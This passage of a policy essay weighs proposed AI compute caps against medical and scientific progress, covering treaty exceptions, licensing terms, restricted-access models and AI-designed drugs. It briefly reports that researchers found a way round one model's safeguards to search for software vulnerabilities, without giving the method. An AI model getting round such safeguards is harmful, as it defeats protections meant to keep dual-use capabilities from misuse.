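- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 12 billion tokens ≈ 2.7e21 FLOP
- Llama 3.1-405B: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 12 billion tokens ≈ 2.9e22 FLOP

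Under MIRI's draft, the DeepSeek update would need no permission, while the Llama update would need permission but uses less than a third of what the draft allows for post-training. The draft is unclear about whether inspectors would add successive updates together. If they did, Llama would reach the limit during its fourth year and DeepSeek-V3 after about 37 years.

The real figures would be higher. Training a model only on new papers tends to erase some of what it learned before, so developers mix in older text, which might double the compute. Training on a paper once also doesn't ensure that the model retains its contents. Updating adds knowledge without much improving ability, so a 2026 model updated with the literature of 2036 would still reason roughly like a 2026 model.

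### Exceptions in MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's treaty exists in two versions. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the later one is the report by Scher and colleagues. Both list medical technology among the activities that might get a carve-out. A carve-out can allow a training run above 1e24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for a run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP.

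The versions differ mainly in who decides on exceptions. Article IV in *If Anyone Builds It* requires a two-thirds vote of an Executive Council, whose 15 members have one vote each. The later report leaves the decision to a technical body under a council that at first consists only of the United States and China.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants an exception | the treaty's agency, after 10 of 15 council members agree | the technical body, if its director considers the activity safe |
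| Who can block it | any six council members | the US or China alone |
| Ordinary runs of 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | go ahead after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency takes more time | need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Information about declared runs | stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | goes to the US and China |

Five of the council seats in the earlier version belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The ten elected members could therefore approve a medical model even if the US and China both voted against it. Neither country seems likely to sign that. The later version is more realistic, and it makes exceptions easier to grant when the two countries are on good terms. But either of them could hold up a cancer model during a trade dispute. A drug company might also hesitate to apply if both governments would receive the details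 of its training run.

The wording is ambiguous. MIRI's May 2026 summary refers to specialised runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes", while the treaty texts say only "medical technology". A protein model would qualify under either phrase, but a successor to Med-Gemini, built on a general model, might not count as narrow. Basic science and mathematics aren't on the list, so the developer of a system like AlphaProof would have to persuade the director that its work was one of the other safe activities.

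Neither version specifies whether an exception can also lift the separate limit on post-training. A regulator would probably want that power, because a large update to an old model may be the least dangerous exception it could grant.

Aguirre's chapter on the caps has no medical exception. Someone who wanted a medical model above 1e27 FLOP would have to persuade regulators to raise the limit for everybody.

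### One international laboratory

Governments could also train models above the cap themselves, in one shared laboratory. A Narrow Path would have such a laboratory do all frontier development. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a version called MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Others, including the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory where many countries share machines that few could afford alone. Some plans with that name are looser and would give the laboratory no monopoly, just as CERN has none on physics. A laboratory of that kind would do nothing to enforce a cap.

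For medicine, the laboratory might train one large base model every few years and let universities and hospitals around the world query it. Inspectors would have a single set of weights to guard, and no sales department would push for a wider release. But researchers would have to convince a committee that their disease deserved attention in the next training run, and every hospital would be exposed to the same model's mistakes.

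Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now. They argue that nobody knows how to align an advanced AI with human values, and that an international body would be no better placed to do it than a company. They mention a globally monitored project, alongside years of success in alignment research, as a possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions.

### What a licence would have to specify

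Suppose a group of cancer institutes wants to train a model with 2e25 FLOP to propose drug combinations. A workable licence would have to settle at least the following:

- The purpose, in terms of actual tasks. "Cancer research" could cover writing software, raising money and running a laboratory's email. Somebody also has to rule on borderline cases.
- The training data. A licence could list material to leave out, and MIRI's inspectors, who would see the data anyway, could check.
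- The security of the weights. Aguirre would assume that users will strip removable safeguards from any widely available model, and that even closed models will spread unless the developer can give very high assurance that they won't. The institutes therefore couldn't publish the weights, and a hospital couldn't keep its own copy. The model would have to run in a guarded data centre.
- The people who may query it, by name or by institution, and who checks them.
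- Logs. Regulators need them to spot misuse, but they may contain patients' records. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, and is preparing a system in which automated monitoring runs on data that stays in the customer's own infrastructure.
- Tests during training as well as afterwards. Both MIRI drafts let the regulator demand checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, and pause a run that shows worrying abilities.
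- Withdrawal. Chips that need regular permission make this technically easy, but doctors would need an older model in reserve so that treatment didn't stop when the licence did.

### Restricted access in practice

AI companies have tried several of these terms since 2025. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) limits access to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users on secure systems. OpenAI began with enterprise customers in the United States, and by September it accepted eligible organisations worldwide.

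In an outside comparison with 57 earlier scores from human experts, the model's best answer out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting the function of unpublished RNA sequences and around the 84th at designing new sequences. The unpublished sequences came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. OpenAI doesn't report what the general model would have scored on the same task.

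OpenAI's separate Life Science Research Special Access Program gives vetted institutions fuller answers in dual-use areas, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or to cause harm. OpenAI still blocks their requests associated with weapons and monitors for abuse. It admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some well-meaning researchers. Applicants need an existing service agreement and must ask their account representative, which is easier for a drug company than for a small university laboratory.

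Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable is generally available, while Mythos is for vetted users and has safeguards designed to permit work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it sent questions about biology and chemistry to an older Opus model, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic planned to give more vetted users access to Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

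On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic said the government was concerned because Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a better filter and later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval.

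In August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that biologists and chemists would still get only Opus models, because Fable would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development. By then a few researchers had joined an access programme that Anthropic was setting up with the US government. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes this programme as invite-only in early September. With Mythos 5.2, life scientists can apply to join.

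Scientists outside the programme can be left with a weaker model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 58.7% for Opus 5.5. The safeguards made almost no difference to the model's overall score, but a biologist limited to Opus 5.5 would have a model that scored about 16 points lower. Switching between models also makes research harder to reproduce, and IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record which model answered each request.

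Google took a simpler course with its co-scientist, working first with chosen research groups and then opening it to individual researchers in May 2026.

These programmes show that companies can vet users and adjust the rules within months. The announcements give no figures for rejected applicants or detected misuse, so they are poor evidence that the vetting works. The programmes are also a weaker test than a licence under a cap would be, because OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to train large general models anyway and restricted some uses afterwards. Under a cap, the medical purpose would be the only reason to let anyone train the model.

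### Whether a licensed model can be anything but general

A model licensed for medicine would still be general. To help with all of medicine, it has to read papers, write code, plan long investigations and work out what people mean, and it could do these things for anyone, not only for doctors and medical researchers.

The evidence mostly supports this objection. Nearly all of Med-PaLM's exam performance came from its general training, and GPT-Rosalind looks similar. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes an update that combines the coding and tool use of the general GPT-5.5 with further strength in biology and chemistry. The updated model beat GPT-5.5 by only 27.5% to 25.1% in medicinal chemistry and 21.6% to 20.4% in genomics. Its lead was larger, 63.2% to 55.8%, on questions about real laboratory protocols. OpenAI designed all three tests. If specialisation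 adds this little, allowing a developer to train a large medical model mostly means allowing it to train a large general one.

Filtering the training data might make the model less general. A developer could leave out hacking, AI research and the more dangerous parts of virology. Evo 2's developers similarly excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. But facts are easier to remove than skills. A model trained without hacking manuals may still be an excellent programmer, and one that can plan a year of cancer research can probably plan other things. Filtering would also do the most damage in infectious disease, because knowing which mutations help a virus escape antibodies is useful both to vaccine designers and to people trying to make the virus worse.

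A narrow interface limits what users can ask. Doctors might submit a record in a fixed format and receive a ranked list of diagnoses, with no way to hold a conversation. That would prevent most casual misuse, but it would rule out anything as open-ended as the co-scientist. A system that accepts free text needs a filter, and filters sometimes fail. Anthropic says its improved filter blocks the technique from Amazon in more than 99% of cases, but it may do worse against techniques that nobody has reported. An interface also offers no protection if someone steals the weights.

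Human supervision suits laboratory science, where someone normally has to approve an experiment and order the materials. But companies have reasons to reduce it. Anthropic has set up a laboratory near San Francisco, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention. Anthropic's spokesperson said human oversight was essential for safety, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026).

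Together these measures could make misuse much harder, but they protect less against loss of control. An interface or a supervisor can limit a model only after it has been trained, and MIRI wants to prevent unpredictable models from being trained. Anyone who accepts MIRI's reasoning should therefore be very reluctant to license a large general model for medicine, while someone who worries mainly about terrorists could reasonably accept one under strict conditions.

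Some exceptions avoid most of the problem. ESM3 and Evo 2 are narrow models only slightly above MIRI's limit, and letting developers train more like them would not bring back any general model. A regulator could also license a developer to repeat an old model's training with the same methods and compute but with current text. The new model would know the current guidelines and should be about as capable as the old one, which people could legally run anyway. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training would take about 3.3e24 FLOP. Neither MIRI draft proposes such a license, but inspectors who already check training code could enforce its terms.

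### Unequal access and pressure for more exceptions

So far, American companies and the US government have decided who gets the restricted models. The June order shows how suddenly access can end. A similar order against GPT-4o could have shut down the tool in Penda's clinics in Nairobi. MIRI's treaty would let only member countries operate AI infrastructure that needs international supervision. Under the version on the book's site, the agency would also have to refuse most sales of AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Patients in those countries might lose access even to old models, although they had no say in whether their government signed.

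The companies also have their own interests in biology. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Anthropic says it is focusing on needs the industry would not address, that it isn't running clinical trials for now, and that its laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a biotechnology firm that applies for access to Mythos may be asking a future competitor for permission and describing its plans in the application. A public licensing body would avoid that conflict.

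Dual-use biology, however, is a reason to restrict access. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found cases in which its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons, though The Korea Times notes some scepticism about the claim. Each additional laboratory with access adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse. But a rule that admits only large, well-secured institutions would exclude many of the researchers who study neglected diseases.

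Exceptions to the cap would probably widen. Access to GPT-Rosalind expanded from American enterprises to the whole world in five months, and Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 partly as a response to customers' complaints about safeguards. "Medical technology" could stretch to cover a mental health companion, a hospital's scheduling assistant or an insurer's claims system. Drug companies would have billions of dollars at stake, and patients would have a strong moral case for exceptions. Aguirre warns that once somebody has built an expensive system, there will be enormous pressure to use it.

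A treaty could limit this by fixing the total compute available for exceptions each year and giving every licence an expiry date. Applicants would then compete with each other instead of asking for a higher limit. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's later draft would help only while at least one of the two governments wanted to refuse exceptions. If companies in both countries were asking for them, each government could approve the other's requests.

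## How much medicine and science would lose

Patients lose out under a compute cap only if the models it blocks would have led to treatments that otherwise come later or never. Emilia Javorsky and Dario Amodei disagree about how likely that is, and neither is neutral. Javorsky is a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Amodei, who used to work in biology, runs Anthropic, which sells frontier models.

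### Javorsky's case

Javorsky (2026) argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that cancer research isn't short of intelligence. By some estimates, the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet she finds that drug approvals stayed flat. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was about 20% when her father was diagnosed with it and 21.9% fourteen years later.

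Javorsky blames poor data first. AlphaFold was trained on a public database of protein structures that laboratories had built up over decades, but the United States has no national collection that links tumour genetics, scans and outcomes. In the essay's summary, she adds that 97% of cures in mice fail in people and that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so a model trained on the literature learns the mistakes too.

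Money and regulation cause further delays. Researchers used AI to find the antibiotic halicin and validated it in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Javorsky says this is because antibiotics are unprofitable, since people take them briefly and doctors hold new ones in reserve. A drug that works very well for 30% of patients may fail its trial because regulators look at the average effect across all patients.

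Some of her evidence is too gloomy. The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved roughly twice as many new drugs a year in the last decade as in the 2000s. But halicin is a good example of a drug whose delay a larger model wouldn't have shortened.

### What her preferred tools run on

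Javorsky wants more money for AI tools that already exist. *The Roadmap Forward*, which accompanies her essay, lists dozens of organisations that build such tools, for purposes from drug design to surgery, but doesn't identify the models they use. In *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, an interview published by the Center for Humane Technology, she credits progress to scientists who train custom models on carefully chosen data, and says "it's not ChatGPT that is unlocking that progress."

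That description fits the tools that read mammograms or predict whether a compound is toxic, but not everything on her list. Schrödinger, one of the drug discovery companies she lists, has used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini. The Arc Institute, which she lists for its work on virtual cells, led the development of Evo 2, a narrow model that is over MIRI's limit. Large drug companies keep most of their AI programmes private, so outsiders can't check them all.

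The roadmap also proposes AI that suggests neglected hypotheses, questions dominant theories and finds overlooked contrarian results in the literature. The AI co-scientist does something close to this with Gemini, and nobody has shown that a small model does it equally well.

Javorsky mainly compares today's tools with superintelligence. She says little about systems in between, such as a somewhat better co-scientist that a biologist still directs. Aguirre's cap would allow much of that intermediate progress, while MIRI's would stop developers from training new base models for it. Her essay therefore supports Aguirre's cap better than MIRI's.

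### Amodei's case

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay of 2024, predicts that powerful AI could give us the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He has in mind a virtual biologist that invents methods, designs experiments, and directs laboratory robots or people. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology.
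2. Talent limits how often these discoveries happen. The same few people keep making them, and many could have come years earlier.
3. Most of them don't depend on each other, so a large number of AI researchers could work on them at once.
4. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often.

He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others.

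His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes. For most of that time, nobody knew what the system did. Laboratory experiments did not confirm until 2007 that it defends bacteria against viruses, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A cleverer reader might have suggested those experiments sooner, but scientists would still have had to run them.

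Experiments may also be hard to automate. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotechnology company NewLimit, told Transformer, a publication about AI, that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, which takes many small decisions in real time. Amodei's virtual biologist could instruct people instead, but then the number of trained people would limit how much it could do.

Amodei and Javorsky agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Amodei accepts that biological data is often poor, that experiments are slow, and that AlphaFold, his proof of principle, is a narrow tool. In 2026, according to Transformer, he wrote that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Javorsky accepts that AI is already useful for designing drugs and predicting toxicity.

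She also agrees that AI can greatly speed up mathematics and physics, where researchers know the basic rules, so her argument is no reason to expect a small loss in mathematics. Proofs don't need clinical trials before people can use them, so a cap that delayed a proof by five years would delay its use by about as long.

Amodei's forecast depends on a system that is highly capable, general and able to work on its own, the kind of system Aguirre and MIRI want to prevent. If he is right, medicine would lose a great deal under any cap that works as intended.

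### AI-designed drugs so far

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, and the agency should decide on it in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Some earlier AI drug candidates have failed, one of them in the first phase of trials.

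In September 2026 Westlake University announced that China had conditionally approved Mprosevir, an AI-assisted drug for mild to moderate COVID-19. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that a chemical screen of 49 billion compounds produced more than 100 candidates, which an AI model cut to nine in a few days. Six of the nine worked well in activity tests. The team took three and a half years to get from the first candidate to the end of clinical trials. This is encouraging, but Global Times is state-linked, AI did only part of the work, and COVID-19 drugs are unusually quick to test because patients recover or get worse within weeks.

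The best trial of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI tested Insilico Medicine's rentosertib in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that lung capacity improved more at higher doses, though the trial had only 71 patients. Insilico took 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, which normally takes three or four years. It chose the molecule in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, so the time saved didn't come from the kind of frontier model a cap would block.

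AI may also help by picking drugs that are more likely to work. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a 45% success rate in Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, for biotechnology companies built around AI. The industry average is 29%. If these companies matched the industry average in the other phases, the same number of candidates would produce 55% more approved drugs. But the data is limited, and these companies may have chosen easier targets.

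None of this shows what large general models add. AlphaFold, a specialized model, removed a real delay, since working out a few protein structures could take most of a doctoral student's time. There seems to be no documented case of a general model bringing a drug to patients sooner. The AI co-scientist's explanation of how genes cross between bacterial species saved no time, because the biologists already had the answer. General models have been good enough for this work for only a few years, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence against them.

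### A twelve-year drug

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, with three years to find a good molecule and nine for animal tests, human trials and approval. If AI halves the discovery time, the total falls by a year and a half, or one eighth. Even instant discovery would save only a quarter, because testing and approval would still take nine years.

| What AI does | Discovery | Testing and approval | Total | Time saved |
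|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 9 years | 12 years | – |
| Halves discovery | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 | 12.5% |
| Makes discovery instant | 0 | 9 | 9 | 25% |
| Halves discovery, cuts testing by a third | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 37.5% |
| Halves discovery, cuts testing to a year | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 79% |

A cap would eliminate only part of these savings, because narrow tools would remain. If narrow tools already cut discovery to a year and a half, as they did for rentosertib, and a frontier model could cut it to one year, the cap would delay each drug by six months. If the frontier model could also shorten testing by three years, the delay would be three and a half years.

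The example leaves out the number of drugs. A general model that proposed twice as many good candidates could eventually double the number of new treatments without making any arrive faster. But somebody would have to pay for twice as many trials and find patients for them, and Javorsky points out that AI can't supply more patients.

### Whether AI can shorten trials

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. A small benefit is hard to tell from chance, so researchers need a large trial to detect it. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients.

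Suppose a trial needs 1,200 patients and recruits 50 a month, so recruitment takes two years. If the drug had twice the effect, the trial would need 300 patients and recruitment would take six months. But if the trial measures survival after five years, researchers still have to wait five years after the last patient joins, so the trial's total length falls only from seven years to five and a half.

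Amodei speculated in an interview that clinical trials might come to take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Her main objection is that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier. She argues that proving a drug works takes no less time when the drug is more likely to work, and she would rather have more and faster early trials in people.

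She is right about most drugs, but a large enough effect can change the evidence regulators ask for. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001, less than three years after the first patients took it. Nearly all patients on an adequate dose in the first trial had their blood counts return to normal, so regulators didn't have to wait for survival figures. AI hasn't produced a drug like this so far. Amodei expects it to find many, and he wants the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

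For other drugs, the best hope is an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts how a patient will do years later. Amodei, Teslo and Javorsky all want better ones. *The Roadmap Forward* calls finding them the most valuable technical problem in medicine and estimates that solving it could shorten decade-long trials to a few years. But checking such a sign properly means following patients through at least one full course of the disease.

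This work may not need a frontier model. Javorsky's favourite source of data is the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. Researchers already get useful predictions from it with ordinary machine learning. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials. The tool has the narrow task of helping pathologists score liver biopsies.

### People who die during the wait

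Aguirre would accept slower cures because nobody could undo a disaster caused by rushing. *Keep the Future Human* adds that new treatments would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or the collapse of society. The obvious objection is that people die during the wait, with cancer alone killing more than 188,000 a week.

A rough calculation shows how much a compute cap must reduce the risk of AI killing everyone to save lives overall. Suppose the cap delays treatments by ten years, and those treatments would have saved a million people a year. The delay then leads to ten million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, going ahead without the cap would kill more people on average if it added more than a 1 in 800 chance of killing everyone. If the treatments would have prevented every cancer death, nearly 10 million a year, the threshold is about 1 in 80.

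These thresholds are low compared with the risks that supporters of a cap have in mind, so the argument for waiting is strong if those supporters are even roughly right and if waiting removes the added risk. A 30-year halt would triple both the deaths and the threshold, while counting future generations would lower the threshold a great deal. The benefits and the risk are also linked. An AI that could do a century of biology in ten years would probably be much harder to control than one that saves six months per drug, so it would be a mistake to weigh the benefits Amodei describes against the risk from today's models.

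An average doesn't show what is fair to someone who is already ill. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a genetic mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would accept a longer wait for a cure, and even the loss of her fertility, if it meant approaching AI more carefully. A cap would apply both to her and to someone with a year to live, who could reasonably choose the opposite.

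Javorsky replies that people will also die waiting for superintelligence, because building it takes money from research that could help sooner. The US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion, about 1.3% of the $540 billion that she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But a cap wouldn't by itself move that money to cancer research. Investors who want to own data centres have no particular reason to fund an unprofitable antibiotic. Investment and licensing deals in AI drug discovery already reached $46 billion in the first half of 2026, though such totals can mislead. In several of the largest partnerships announced in 2025, the partner paid only 2% of the advertised sum upfront, and the rest depended on the drugs' success.
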